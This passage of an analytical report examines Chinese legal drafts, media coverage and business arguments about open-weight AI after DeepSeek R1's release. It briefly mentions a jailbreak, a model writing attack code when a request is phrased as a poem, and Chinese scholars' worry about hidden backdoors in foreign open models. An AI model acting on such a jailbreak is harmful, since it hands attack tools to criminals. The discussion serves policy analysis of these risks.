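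The same company could face penalties much earlier under the Model AI Law. The AI office would decide whether to put such models on the negative list, and in version 1.0 it had to consider the harm they could do if somebody illegally acquired or used them. If they were on the list, the company would need a permit before developing them. Under version 1.0, the office would have ten working days for an initial check and 45 days for the full review, which it could extend by ten more. A company that went ahead without a permit could be fined up to 4% of its yearly revenue, or 80 million yuan, even if nobody proved that the model had harmed anyone.

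If the model was not on the list, the company could register it and publish. After the attack on the hospital, the company could ask for reduced liability only if it could show a compliance system and safety measures that met national standards. Neither draft has a rule specifically against publishing powerful weights, but the CASS group's Model AI Law would let regulators block the most dangerous open releases if they put those models on the list. The Scholars' Proposal would give them no comparable power over a free open-source model.

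### What the drafters changed after January 2025

Ten weeks after R1 came out, the news service MLex reported on an updated academic proposal in *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (3 April 2025). The changes the article describes match version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, which the drafters issued in several languages that June. The main clauses on open source developed as follows.

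| Clause | Version 1.0 (August 2023) | Version 2.0 (April 2024) | Version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability of open-source developers | No special treatment | None for certain code modules if the developer discloses the risks; possible relief for AI systems if the developer meets safety conditions | Same as 2.0 |
| Permits for AI on the negative list | Required | Required | Required |
| State support | For platforms and communities | Also for projects and foundations | Same as 2.0 |
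| Definition of open-source AI | None | None | Added; includes access to the weights |
| Training on copyrighted works | No special rule for open source | No special rule for open source | Allowed without permission or payment unless the owner objects |

The liability exemption therefore stayed the same, but the overall advantages of open source grew. Under the new copyright rule, the developer of an open-source foundation model can train it on any legally obtained work whose owner has not explicitly refused. The drafters encourage developers to pay but do not require it. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a similar freedom for all developers in 2024, but version 3.0 limits it to open-source ones. This is a valuable commercial advantage, but it has no bearing on how dangerous a model is.

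The new definition is more ambiguous. Open-source AI must have accessible weights under an open-source licence, and people must be able to run and modify it. Depending on the model's technical characteristics, the developer must also supply suitable training data, a full description of the parameters, or documents on safety and compliance. Because the list uses "or", a model like R1 would probably qualify even though DeepSeek kept its training data private. That would confirm that open-weight models count as open source, which would help their developers. But a company could no longer claim the exemption for a model whose licence forbids modification.

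Version 3.0 also includes tax deductions for open-source research and encourages public bodies to buy open-source products that meet national standards, though Kazeeva does not list these among the additions. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps both these incentives and a risk-based licensing system. The drafters also left the safety conditions for open-source developers unchanged, although these would have been an obvious thing to drop or soften if R1's success had made caution unwelcome.

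The group did not tighten the rules as open models became much stronger, but it had not excluded the strongest models in 2024 either. Its attitude to open release hardly changed, which is more consistent with a group that had already made up its mind than with a debate that narrowed. It is unclear whether R1 influenced the copyright rule, since the drafters may have been working on it before January.

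In early 2026 the CASS group outlined ten changes for a version 4.0. The full text had not appeared when *AI Safety in China* described them. The group wanted developers to guard against the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, including catastrophes that might result from a loss of control or from failures spreading between systems. Developers would have to monitor these risks throughout a model's life and prepare for emergencies. These duties go well beyond anything the group added in 2025, but the newsletter's summary does not mention whether they would apply to open-source developers, who could hardly monitor a model after its release.

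Zhang Linghan's group does not seem to have published a revised draft since R1's release, so there is no later version to compare with Article 95.

### Both groups in one article

The leaders of the two drafts, Zhou Hui of the CASS group and Zhang Linghan, wrote together about open source after R1. They were among the eight colleagues who joined Zhu Yue and He Bo in writing *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, published in Science on 10 October 2025. At least five of the ten, including Zhou, are also listed as drafters of version 3.0.

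According to Kazeeva's summary, they described six pillars of Chinese regulation that support openness. Two are "presumptive" exemptions, for scientific research and for open-source AI, and they said the open-source exemption includes frontier models. The other pillars are fast court decisions on AI disputes, a flexible approach to the use of AI in research, ethics reviews backed by technical standards, and testing in stages, as with self-driving cars. In Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), a more practical account for a general audience, the exemptions cover a company that releases a model on a platform such as Hugging Face, and researchers who use one for academic work rather than to serve the public.

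The team in effect presented as existing practice something close to what the Scholars' Proposal would have made law. Because the 2023 registration rules covered public services, a company that only published weights already faced much lighter requirements. The team concluded, in Xinhua's words, that the system had been "notably effective" in encouraging open-source innovation while keeping risks under control.

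This article is the best evidence in the legal literature that R1 strengthened the case for openness over caution. Ten experts, including the leaders of both drafts, publicly praised a system that exempts even the most capable open models, and neither Kazeeva's summary nor Xinhua's report mentions a call for stricter treatment of them. But the article fits what both leaders had proposed in 2024, so it does not show that either had changed position. Some of the ten also worked for Alibaba or DeepSeek, which release open models and benefit from light rules, so their support for openness may owe more to business than to patriotism. The word "presumptive" also leaves room for caution, since a presumption normally holds only until someone shows a reason to set it aside.

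### A power to stop AI, and a plan for open weights

Zhou Hui supported this system but also wanted strong powers for the state. In an academic journal essay, which *AI Safety in China* summarised in late 2025, he called for a comprehensive AI law as an urgent priority. He argued that existing rules were fragmented and poorly enforced, and that China could not develop AI first and regulate it later. Citing warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, he wanted the State Council to be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

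By this comparison's standard, Zhou's essay does not count as urging caution about open weights. The newsletter reports no argument in it about releasing model weights, and he would give the State Council the same power over closed systems. But suspending an open model would only work before its release, so his proposal could still greatly affect open release. He also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

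Zhang Linghan's university published a similar article in early 2026 on ten research topics in AI law, which again dealt with AI in general. Its contributors warned that AI's risks, including misuse and loss of control, were changing from local and controllable to "systemic and extreme". They wanted safety standards for the most advanced systems and rules on who should be responsible for extreme risks. Chinese state media shared the article widely, so lawyers could evidently still warn publicly about AI a year after R1.

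Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, addressed open weights directly in a paper that *AI Safety in China* covered in spring 2026. They compared American and European rules on open-source AI and made proposals for China. Zhang had earlier co-written the *Science* article with nine others. In their abstract, they argue that strict regulation made the European Union miss a "golden window" for technological progress, and they want Chinese policy to rely mainly on incentives. They also saw no urgent need to regulate open models yet.

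They thought this could change quickly, for example if the models suddenly became much more capable. China, they argued, had no adequate way to assess the risks of open models, to track how they spread, or to detect hidden backdoors in foreign ones. They proposed a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess these risks together. It would use common methods and standards. They also sorted open models into three tiers:

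- limited risk, for models with low capability or restricted distribution
- medium risk, for models that people could use for good or harm but whose distribution remains controllable
- high risk, for very capable models that would pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious actors

Liao and Zhang were mildly cautious about open weights, wanting assessment now and leaving stricter measures for later. Their proposal is more specific than Chinese experts' demands in 2023 and 2024 to register open-source copies or certify all models, because it bases the tiers on what a model can do and how far it can spread. Concordia AI thought the ideas on controlling the spread of highly capable models were especially concrete. In about half a year, Zhang Taolüe had gone from co-writing a defence of China's open approach to helping design a way of limiting it. The two positions are compatible, since a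 lawyer can support an exemption today and prepare for it to become too risky. That might happen with an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, a case that Webster also considers.

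## How party media and the public celebrated DeepSeek

Legal scholars have a small readership, but most Chinese people heard about R1 on their phones around the Spring Festival holiday, during a wave of national pride. Sheehan's account of Chinese policymaking suggests that people have less room to argue about a subject as it gains political weight. If that is right, warning about open weights would become much riskier only if the pride extended to the open release itself, and someone can be proud of a cheap and clever Chinese model without caring whether strangers can download it.

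### Where the enthusiasm came from

In *信息高风险时代的新闻创新与人工智能*, an article on how journalism should respond to AI, the Nanjing University media scholars Wang Chenyao and Feng Li (2025) describe how Chinese news organisations were slow to cover R1. Technology enthusiasts began discussing the model on foreign social media after its release on 20 January. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it at Davos on 22 January, and two days later CNBC reported that it might threaten the American lead in AI. It became a popular topic on Chinese social networks on 26 January, when the game developer Feng Ji posted that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the scale of *guoyun*, or national destiny. Most Chinese news organisations began large-scale coverage only after 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply.

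Wang Chenyao and Feng Li blame newsrooms for not treating AI as a beat that needs its own reporters and sources. This may also help explain why the early coverage carried so few warnings. Journalists who overlooked the release for a week were unlikely to ask what people might do with the weights.

Official accounts reacted faster. Graphika, a New York firm that analyses online activity, found that accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had promoted the launch in the days before American technology stocks fell, according to Reuters' *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*. They used X, Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese services Weibo and Toutiao to promote the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance in AI. It is unclear how much of the later enthusiasm they caused. MERICS (2025), a German research institute that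 studies China, describes Chinese internet users as proud of a private company's success, and some of them as surprised by the praise from abroad. Their surprise suggests that they weren't following an official script, so at least part of the reaction was probably spontaneous.

### National destiny and a forged reply

The word *guoyun* combines the characters for "state" and "fate". The freelance writer Afra explains in *DeepSeek and Destiny* that, in traditional Chinese cosmology, the fate of the state followed the patterns of the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. The word also had a political precedent from 2018, when Xi Jinping told the country's leading scientists that reform was a matter of national destiny. Feng Ji had therefore chosen a word that sounded traditional and was politically safe.

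Feng, who runs Game Science, the Hangzhou studio behind the hit game *Black Myth: Wukong*, was well placed to start a patriotic story about technology. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the internet security company Qihoo 360, made the rivalry more explicit by presenting DeepSeek as a key member of a Chinese "AI Avengers Team" against the United States. Headline writers took up the theme of destiny, though one asked whether DeepSeek could really change destiny.

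The trending topics on Weibo in late January were also about beating America. ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025) lists hashtags about DeepSeek overtaking ChatGPT in the American app store, an alleged cyberattack on the company from American addresses, and Americans' anxiety. It also quotes academics, including Shen Yi and Liu Dian of Fudan University, on the balance of power between the two countries. None of these hashtags or quotations mentions that anyone could download the weights. In its first days, the popular celebration seems to have politicized DeepSeek more than it politicized open release.

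On 28 January, Chinese New Year's Eve, a forged reply to Feng Ji began to circulate under the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It made DeepSeek's openness part of the story. In Afra's translation, the fake Liang modestly described the decision to go open-source as adding "a few more screws" to the edifice of Chinese AI. He said the nation's real destiny lay in a group of stubborn fools who used code as bricks and algorithms as steel to build bridges to the future. Many readers believed the reply was real and shared it.

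In early 2025 Wang Chenyao showed eight groups of first-year students five news items, including the forged Liang reply, and asked them to find the only real one. Six groups chose a fake, although the article does not record how many chose the Liang reply. On 19 February a commentator on the *People's Daily* website praised young Hangzhou entrepreneurs who use code as bricks and algorithms as steel bars to build a bridge to the future. The wording is too close to the forgery's to be a coincidence. The commentator may have unknowingly borrowed the line from the forgery, or picked up a phrase that was in wide circulation by then. Either way, an invented account of why DeepSeek shared its work had probably reached the party press.

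The real Liang kept quiet, which was normal according to a reporter for the magazine Rest of World, who told Columbia Journalism Review that "attention is bad for a Chinese tech entrepreneur". Founders especially fear that foreign journalists will turn whatever they say into a story about the United States and China. Liang's silence during these weeks is therefore no evidence of what he thought about the risks of open weights.

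Chinese engineers had their own reasons to be proud of openness. Afra quotes the writer Kevin Xu, who says Chinese programmers are zealous about open source. They know that many foreigners assume Chinese technology is stolen, and they want to make something good enough for foreigners to take for free. Xu says explicitly that this is not a political statement. But if he is right, a call to restrict releases would have upset engineers even without the party's encouragement.

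Afra links the national mood to the trauma of the pandemic and to other successes that winter, such as the record-breaking animated film *Nezha 2*. This is one writer's impression, drawn mainly from social media. A reader living in China commented under the essay that they had seen very little sign of greater optimism in daily life.

### How the *People's Daily* website told the story

The fullest study of the party press is *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (2025), by Emma Lupano of the University of Cagliari. Lupano searched People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, for commentaries that mentioned DeepSeek over two months. She found 27, totalling about 65,000 characters, the earliest from 6 February. She used a program to find terms that appeared unusually often in them compared with a large collection of Chinese web pages from 2017, then closely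 read the passages around those terms.

The terms fell into three groups, which concerned private companies, China as a "strong country", and China as a generous partner to other nations. "Chinese-style modernisation" ranked first, followed by "non-state economy" and its synonyms. This ranking needs some caution, because party slogans that spread after 2017 will score high in almost any recent commentary, whether or not it mentions DeepSeek. A comparison with other *People's Daily* commentaries from early 2025 would have shown more clearly what set the DeepSeek ones apart. Lupano's close reading, the more useful half of the study, doesn't depend on the ranking.

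She found that the commentators took little interest in the company itself. Only one of the 27 pieces briefly discussed its technology and talented staff. The others usually mentioned DeepSeek as one of the "six little dragons", a popular name for six innovative Hangzhou firms, and then turned to the abilities of the Chinese people as a whole. One commentator wrote in March that the party had mastered the "key" to innovation. The commentaries presented DeepSeek's success as a collective success under party leadership. Lupano had noticed the same treatment years earlier, when the Chinese retailer Suning bought the football club Inter Milan, so this habit of the party press is not specific to AI.

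Above all, the commentators stressed that the models were open-source. On 18 February, one wrote that DeepSeek's open model had made AI easier to use, and described the six firms' research and products as public goods that could in principle benefit every country. On 26 February, another presented support for open-source AI as part of China's help for developing countries. The commentators called this "technological equality".

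The commentaries contrasted DeepSeek's openness with American selfishness. "Small yard, high fence" is an American expression for a policy of guarding a few sensitive technologies very strictly, mainly through export controls. Lupano found that the commentaries also used the Chinese version of the phrase to criticise companies such as OpenAI for keeping their models closed. This treats two different decisions as one. A government that bans chip exports wants to hold another country back, whereas a company may keep its weights private to make money or because it fears what criminals would do with them. None of the passages Lupano quotes mentions the fear of criminal use.

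Commentators thus turned one company's decision into a national virtue. DeepSeek published R1's weights for its own reasons and could have withheld them. Once commentators credit the release to China and treat it as a gift to poorer countries, it no longer looks like a product decision with benefits and drawbacks to weigh. Anyone who proposes delaying the next release then seems to be asking China to break a promise and behave like OpenAI. By the same logic, Baidu was selfish to favour closed models in 2024, but the commentators directed that criticism at Americans.

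That is the strongest support in the party press for the idea that the celebration left less room for caution, but it rests on what readers might infer. The quoted commentators did not attack anyone in China for wanting limits on open models or claim that every future model must be open. They were praising a release that nobody could undo, so they had no practical reason to discuss whether it should have gone ahead.

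Lupano's method could not have answered the question either. She was studying how the commentaries portray China, not looking for warnings. Her search would have missed news reports and any commentary on the dangers of AI that did not name DeepSeek. She also had no comparable set of commentaries from 2024, so her study cannot show whether the *People's Daily* website used to be more cautious about open models.

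### A calmer tone at home

The study also draws a comparison with the Italian edition of the *People's Daily*, where Lupano found 15 texts from the same period, totalling about 5,200 words. The Italian edition began covering DeepSeek earlier, on 31 January, and used more dramatic language. Its writers described how DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry and caused alarm there. They often quoted admiring foreigners and pointed out that Nvidia and other large American firms were adding DeepSeek to their platforms.

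The Chinese commentators were more restrained. They avoided the language of war, played down DeepSeek's achievements, and called China a "major country" in technology that was still becoming a "strong" one. Lupano suggests that this wording justifies the party's continuing rule by presenting China's bright future as a goal still to be reached.

The two sets are not quite alike, because the Italian edition published so few commentaries that Lupano had to include news reports, and a report on a stock market crash will naturally sound more dramatic than an essay on private enterprise. Still, the difference in tone matters for the narrowing hypothesis, since one would expect the more dramatic tone at home if the party had wanted to stir up feeling against doubters. The provincial authorities were also fairly measured. Soon after the app topped the download charts, an official commentary, translated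 in Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek*, noted that the model was "open-source for the world" but also discussed what people could learn from DeepSeek's sudden rise.

### Xi Jinping meets the entrepreneurs

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping held a rare meeting with leading business figures at the Great Hall of the People in Beijing. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, attracted the most attention. He had largely vanished from public life after he criticised the banking system and regulators halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial arm in November 2020. Observers took Xi's handshake with him as a sign that more than four years of pressure on technology companies was ending. Liang Wenfeng also attended, and state television showed him sitting next to the head of Tencent.

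In the following weeks the *People's Daily* website published commentaries that repeated Xi's words on the value of private companies. Lupano reads them as offering entrepreneurs state support on the condition that they serve the nation, behave ethically and share their wealth. A company that gave away its best model met these conditions well, although the commentators were asking for money and jobs more than for model weights.

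Meanwhile, government offices began using DeepSeek. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI to help them* (2025) reports that local officials were told for the first time to use a specific AI model when making decisions. Several cities launched online services based on DeepSeek, and universities added R1 to their teaching systems when the spring semester began.

After February, anyone who criticised DeepSeek was criticising a company whose founder Xi had received and whose software officials were using, which may well have made people more careful. This official attention also came with closer supervision, including the reported travel limits on DeepSeek's staff. But the meeting was about private business in general. Neither Lupano's account nor the press reports mention any discussion of open models there, and nobody needed to favour open weights to be invited.

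### What the sentiment studies measured

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure the public mood with software that sorts text into positive, neutral and negative. The largest of these studies, *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 59,679 of the 86,008 Weibo posts it collected. It rated 46.3% as positive, 39.6% as neutral and 14.0% as negative, according to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. The number of posts peaked on 27 January and again on 19 March.

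Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one, but there were still more than 8,000 negative posts, so Weibo evidently tolerated many complaints about DeepSeek. The content of those complaints matters more here than their number, and it can't be determined from a percentage. A complaint about a slow server and a warning about cyberattacks using open models would both count as negative. The researchers could also analyse only posts that were still online when they collected them. If censors had already deleted critical posts, the data would overstate how positive the public was.

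News coverage was more neutral than the talk of national destiny might suggest. A study compared 14 articles from Chinese outlets with 13 from Western ones, all in English, using software to label each statement.

| Source of the articles | Statements | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese outlets | 490 | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Western outlets | 549 | 8% | 66% | 27% |

The gap between the two groups is statistically significant but small. It is also weak evidence of how much each group criticized DeepSeek, because much of the negative language in the Chinese articles was about American export controls and politicians. All the articles were in English, so the Chinese ones were mainly for foreign readers, and Lupano found that the Italian edition used a different tone for such readers.

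Foreign academics were enthusiastic as well. *Positive sentiments in early academic literature on DeepSeek*, by He, Giangan and colleagues, analysed early papers that had DeepSeek in the title, abstract or keywords. Most came from computer science, engineering and medicine. The papers were positive overall and paid little attention to ethics or politics, whereas early research on ChatGPT had been mainly critical. The study left out papers in Chinese because its software could not compare sentiment fairly across languages. A free model that people could run themselves therefore won praise even in a literature largely beyond the reach of Chinese censors, which makes it harder to explain similar enthusiasm in China by political pressure alone.

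All three studies measure praise, which can be abundant even when nobody is suppressing warnings. None of them includes a count of warnings about publishing weights, so they cannot replace the missing before-and-after count.

### Zheng Yongnian and other critics

The best-known Chinese warning about the celebration came from Zheng Yongnian, a prominent government adviser who heads the school of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus. In an essay posted on one of the university's social media accounts in February 2025, he wrote that DeepSeek had "naturally spawned a wave of strong nationalist sentiment" and that too much nationalism would harm China in the technology race. *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over*, in *The Korea Times*, takes its account of the essay from the *South China Morning Post*.

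Zheng worried about overconfidence. He pointed out that China still could not make the most advanced chips and that its data were poor, partly because its internet is not very open and partly because companies, government departments and regions do not share their data. He thought DeepSeek had changed none of this.

In the same essay, he called for a national policy that AI models should be open source, and his warning did not concern the dangers of open weights. He argued that Chinese companies had often built closed products on open Western foundations and would fall behind if they kept doing so. He also wanted China to relax its AI regulation moderately, because he thought too many rules were driving talent abroad. Company leaders and commentators made similar cases for openness that year.

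The essay is evidence against a general ban on sober commentary, because a well-known scholar was able to tell the public, in the same month as Xi's meeting, that the celebration had gone too far, and to criticise the closed internet as well. But Zheng, as an adviser to the government, has more freedom than most people, and he used it to argue for looser rules and more open models. It is not known what would have happened to someone of equal standing who wanted DeepSeek to hold back its next model.

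Chinese media also published less famous doubters. On 24 February, a week after the meeting in Beijing, the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that journalists had used DeepSeek's model to write a question for Liang. The question was whether the company's low costs came from cheap computing power that its parent firm had hoarded, rather than from better algorithms. According to the magazine, this question covered most of the controversy around DeepSeek, and R1 had proved only that Liang could make a model almost as good as OpenAI's latest.

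That passage does not count the release of the weights among the main disputes, even though the journalist was willing to deny DeepSeek's originality at the height of the celebration. Fear is a poor explanation for the omission, since the charge that DeepSeek had merely spent its parent's money was surely more insulting than questioning the release. More probably, few people in China were arguing about the weights.

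Medical researchers went further and criticised how hospitals were using the model. Tsinghua University's *In the Media* page lists a report headed "DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon', Chinese medical researchers warn". This criticism is closer to the issue of open weights, because hospitals can run an open-weight model themselves. But the headline is about hospitals moving too quickly, and rules for hospitals could address that without limiting what DeepSeek publishes.

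Some scholars praised the release while writing about risk. The Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) began his March essay, *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era"), by admiring the high performance, low cost and free open release of DeepSeek's models. He thought they had given the whole population an unprecedented education in AI.

### The search for censorship orders

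The clearest evidence of suppression would be a written order. Chinese authorities regularly send editors instructions on how to handle sensitive news, and journalists sometimes leak them. China Digital Times, a US-based website, has published hundreds of these directives since 2010, according to VOA (2021). They can be very specific. After an attack at a hospital in January 2020, for example, authorities told editors to follow official sources, play the story down and not link it to related events. China Digital Times (2025) cautions that officials sometimes give such orders orally, so the published wording may be inexact, and that some orders apply only to one region or sector.

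Four web searches in English and one in Chinese found no leaked directive about coverage of DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the authorities silenced critics of its open release, because most directives probably never leak and five searches can easily miss one that did. An official order to editors not to exaggerate DeepSeek's success would fit the restrained tone that Lupano found in the domestic commentaries, but there is no evidence of such an order either.

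The only direct claim of censorship comes from ThePrint's article, published within days of the surge in interest. In it, Sana Hashmi, a fellow at a Taiwanese foundation, writes that Chinese platforms also censor discussion of DeepSeek's limitations, but she gives no example of a deleted post or a punished author. She had just described how the model avoids questions about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, so by "limitations" she probably meant this political censorship. Chinese platforms may well remove complaints about it, but such complaints are not calls for DeepSeek to keep the model's weights private.

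The party also shapes coverage in ways other than deletion. The China Media Project emphasises what the party calls "public opinion guidance", which includes telling journalists which facts to stress and restricting their access to events. Editors under such guidance could fill their pages with praise for technological equality without ever receiving an order about the risks of open weights.

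## How company leaders and policy commentators argued for open source in 2025

Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, was one of the most prominent Chinese critics of open models before R1. He argued for closed models throughout 2024 but changed his mind within a month of R1's release. His criticism had not been about danger, so his quick reversal is not good evidence that the debate narrowed.

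### What Robin Li had against open models

On 11 April 2024, Li told Baidu's staff that he saw little significance in open-source models, according to *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* (Liu Jia, 2024). He said that most of them were small and that nobody had tested them at scale. He argued that closed models reasoned better and answered faster, which he counted as a cost advantage. TechNode (2024) quotes him as saying that "being closed source allows us to make money", and that a company needs money to attract computing power and talent.

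Li also rejected the comparison with open-source software. Programmers everywhere can read and improve the code of Linux, a free operating system. Meta invites people to contribute to its open model, Llama, but Li pointed out that Meta was still the main developer. People who look at a model's weights also cannot see why they have the values they have. This point was the closest Li came to a safety argument, because it casts doubt on whether outsiders can check an open model for faults, but he used it to show that a company gets little free help from releasing its weights. Neither account of the speech mentions misuse by criminals or anyone else. The only remark about security is Liu Jia's own, that openness reduces Meta's control over it.

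Li made similar remarks later that year. On 4 July he told the audience at WAIC that open and closed models were both useless without applications, as Liu Jia reported in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (2024). That month, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*, he also called open models an "intellectual tax", slang for money that people waste because they don't know better. In a closed-door speech in September, he predicted that Chinese models would probably fall further behind OpenAI's, and he called open models inefficient. According to TMTPost's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.*, he reasoned that the customers of a commercial model share the cost of the hardware, while someone who runs an open model alone has to pay for all of it.

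His opponents also focused on which kind of model was better to buy and sell. Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360, who later put DeepSeek in his "AI Avengers Team", told a Harvard forum in April 2024 that it was "nonsense" to call open models inferior, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024). Caixin's AI-generated summary of the article describes a designer in Zhejiang province who found closed models too expensive and too risky, and built his system on one of Alibaba's open models instead. Others worried that customers who relied on Baidu's tools would lose control of their data. Neither side seems to have considered what a criminal might do with either kind of model.

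### Baidu changes course

At a summit in Dubai on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out, Li said that if companies open things up, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it", which spreads the technology faster. Reuters' *Baidu pushes for more AI spend despite DeepSeek’s success* (2025) described this as a softening of his stance. Sriram and Mo reported in *China’s Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move* that Baidu announced that week that it would make its next generation of models open-source from June.

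On 18 February, during the *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, a Citigroup analyst asked Li to explain the decision. He answered that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that open-sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption. He also said the decision reflected Baidu's deep confidence in its technological leadership.

The first reason is more convincing than the second. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, was one of China's first rivals to ChatGPT but had struggled to attract users. Fortune (2025) reports that chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI had overtaken it in popularity, while developers abroad paid more attention to the open models of Alibaba and DeepSeek. This fits the rule Li Hang of ByteDance had repeated on the 2024 panel, that the leader keeps its models closed and companies further back may open theirs.

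Baidu could also afford to give a model away because it sells computing. Its advertising revenue fell 7% in the last quarter of 2024, while revenue from its AI cloud business rose 26%. Another executive on the call said that customers who used models through Baidu's platform, which already offered DeepSeek's models as well as Ernie, tended to spend more on its cloud services. Li had argued in 2024 that closed models bring in the money that pays for computing, but he could now hope that an open model would attract cloud customers.

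Li talked about the safety of Baidu's driverless taxis several times on the call. He did not mention that people might misuse Ernie once they had the weights, or that Baidu had signed a promise on open-source safety two months earlier. Baidu upgraded Ernie to version 4.5 in March (Fortune) and published the weights on 30 June (Fan, 2025, *Baidu open-sources Ernie 4.5 multimodal AI model*). It released ten models, the largest with 424 billion weights, under a licence that permits commercial use (TechNode, 2025).

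The objection to open release that Li dropped, then, had never been a warning about its dangers. Politics may have played some part in his change of position. Party commentators were starting to call closed American companies selfish, and a Chinese company that defended closed models that spring would have seemed at odds with them. But Baidu announced its plan the week before Xi Jinping met the entrepreneurs on 17 February, so that meeting cannot have prompted it, and the commercial reasons were strong enough on their own. Nor had Li come to believe in openness. He told the investors that models, open or closed, become valuable only when they solve real problems at scale, which is almost what he had said at WAIC seven months before.

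### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

In February 2025, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the misuse argument to Fu Ying on a panel at the Paris AI summit, and she had to answer it in public. Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University. Bengio had led the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished reading the Chinese translation.

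The BBC's original report, *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, describes an exchange between Fu and Bengio about open source. Fu acknowledged that Chinese developers moved faster than Western ones and that this caused plenty of problems. She argued that building on open-source foundations was the most effective way to prevent harm, because it gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She added that the big American companies made people nervous by hiding how their models work. Bengio replied that open source also left the technology open to criminals, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

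A week later, Fu published her own, more carefully worded account, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. She presents the case for openness as the view of Chinese academics and companies, who believe that open source, "despite its risks", helps people find and fix weaknesses in time. She considers the complete opacity of some large companies' models more worrying. She also reports Bengio's objection that bad actors could misuse open models. Her readers were probably mostly foreign, so the article does not show what she would have written for a Chinese newspaper.

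Fu and Bengio were talking about different kinds of fault. A researcher might discover, for example, that a model gives wrong doses for a common medicine. Everyone who uses the model wants that mistake corrected, so hospitals and app makers will switch when the developer publishes a better version. Fu's argument works well in this case, because the correction comes sooner when more people examine the model.

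If a researcher discovers that a model will write working attack code when someone phrases the request as a poem, a company with a closed model can fix the problem for every user on its own servers. A company that has published the weights can only release a new version and ask people to use it, and criminals will keep the old one. Finding the weakness may still help defenders prepare for attacks, but openness doesn't let anyone fix the criminals' copies, which matter most.

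Which kind of fault matters more depends on what the model can do and how much outsiders can learn from its weights. Fu's case was stronger for R1 than it would be for a model that gave an unskilled attacker real new abilities. With the weights, outsiders can run as many tests as they like and study what happens inside the model as it answers, which they can't do with ChatGPT. But Robin Li had a point in 2024 when he said that weights can't be understood by reading them the way code can.

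Fu also made her case easier by comparing open models with completely opaque ones. A developer can keep the weights private and still let independent experts test the model thoroughly, which would give outsiders some of the benefits she wanted without handing the model to criminals. Neither account of the panel suggests that she discussed this option.

Fu's argument predated the celebration of R1, as Zhang Hongjiang had made the same case on the 2024 panel, where he also demanded safety certification. In Paris, Fu mentioned that China supported testing systems according to their level of risk, but she did not apply this to the release of weights. Because Zhang and Fu are different people, this contrast doesn't show that anyone softened a position. Fu was still willing to raise alarming topics. She told the Paris panel that she feared a high probability of "the machine winning" if countries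 could not get along, the South China Morning Post reported.

### Exporting models to set standards

By the summer, some commentators were treating open models as a tool of foreign policy. One was Liu Shaoshan, who founded a robotics company and directs a robotics centre at a research institute in Shenzhen. His essay, *China's AI Gambit*, appeared in GBA Review on 23 June 2025, and ChinaTalk published an English translation. It starts from a remark by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had told the US Senate in May that the AI race would be won by whichever country's technology the rest of the world adopted. Liu thought American tariffs and export controls had given China an opening.

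Liu took his model from the history of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data on the internet. To explain how the United States spread these rules, he used the sociologist Everett Rogers's 1962 theory, which sorts people by how readily they adopt new things. Liu matched each group with a method.

| Users to win over | How the United States spread TCP/IP | What Liu wants China to do |
|---|---|---|
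| Innovators | Developed advanced networks through military research | Match or beat the best American models |
| Early adopters | Put the rules into freely available Unix software | Publish models, documentation and tools |
| Early majority | Made TCP/IP compulsory on its network from 1 January 1983 | Build Chinese formats and tests into international standards |
| Everyone else | Sent engineers to lead international technical bodies | Send experts to those bodies and to emerging markets |

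Liu considered R1 good enough to interest innovators but thought China was weak in the middle two rows. He wrote that Llama 2 alone had more downloads and citations on Hugging Face than all Chinese open models combined. Chinese experts also led only one of the five working groups in the main international committee on AI standards. Liu therefore wanted the government to fund more work on standards and help build a "Chinese Hugging Face". He also recommended a shortcut he called "code-as-standard", in which Chinese companies would build their own standards into open software and exported products. Once enough people abroad used them, the standards would apply in practice without a committee's approval.

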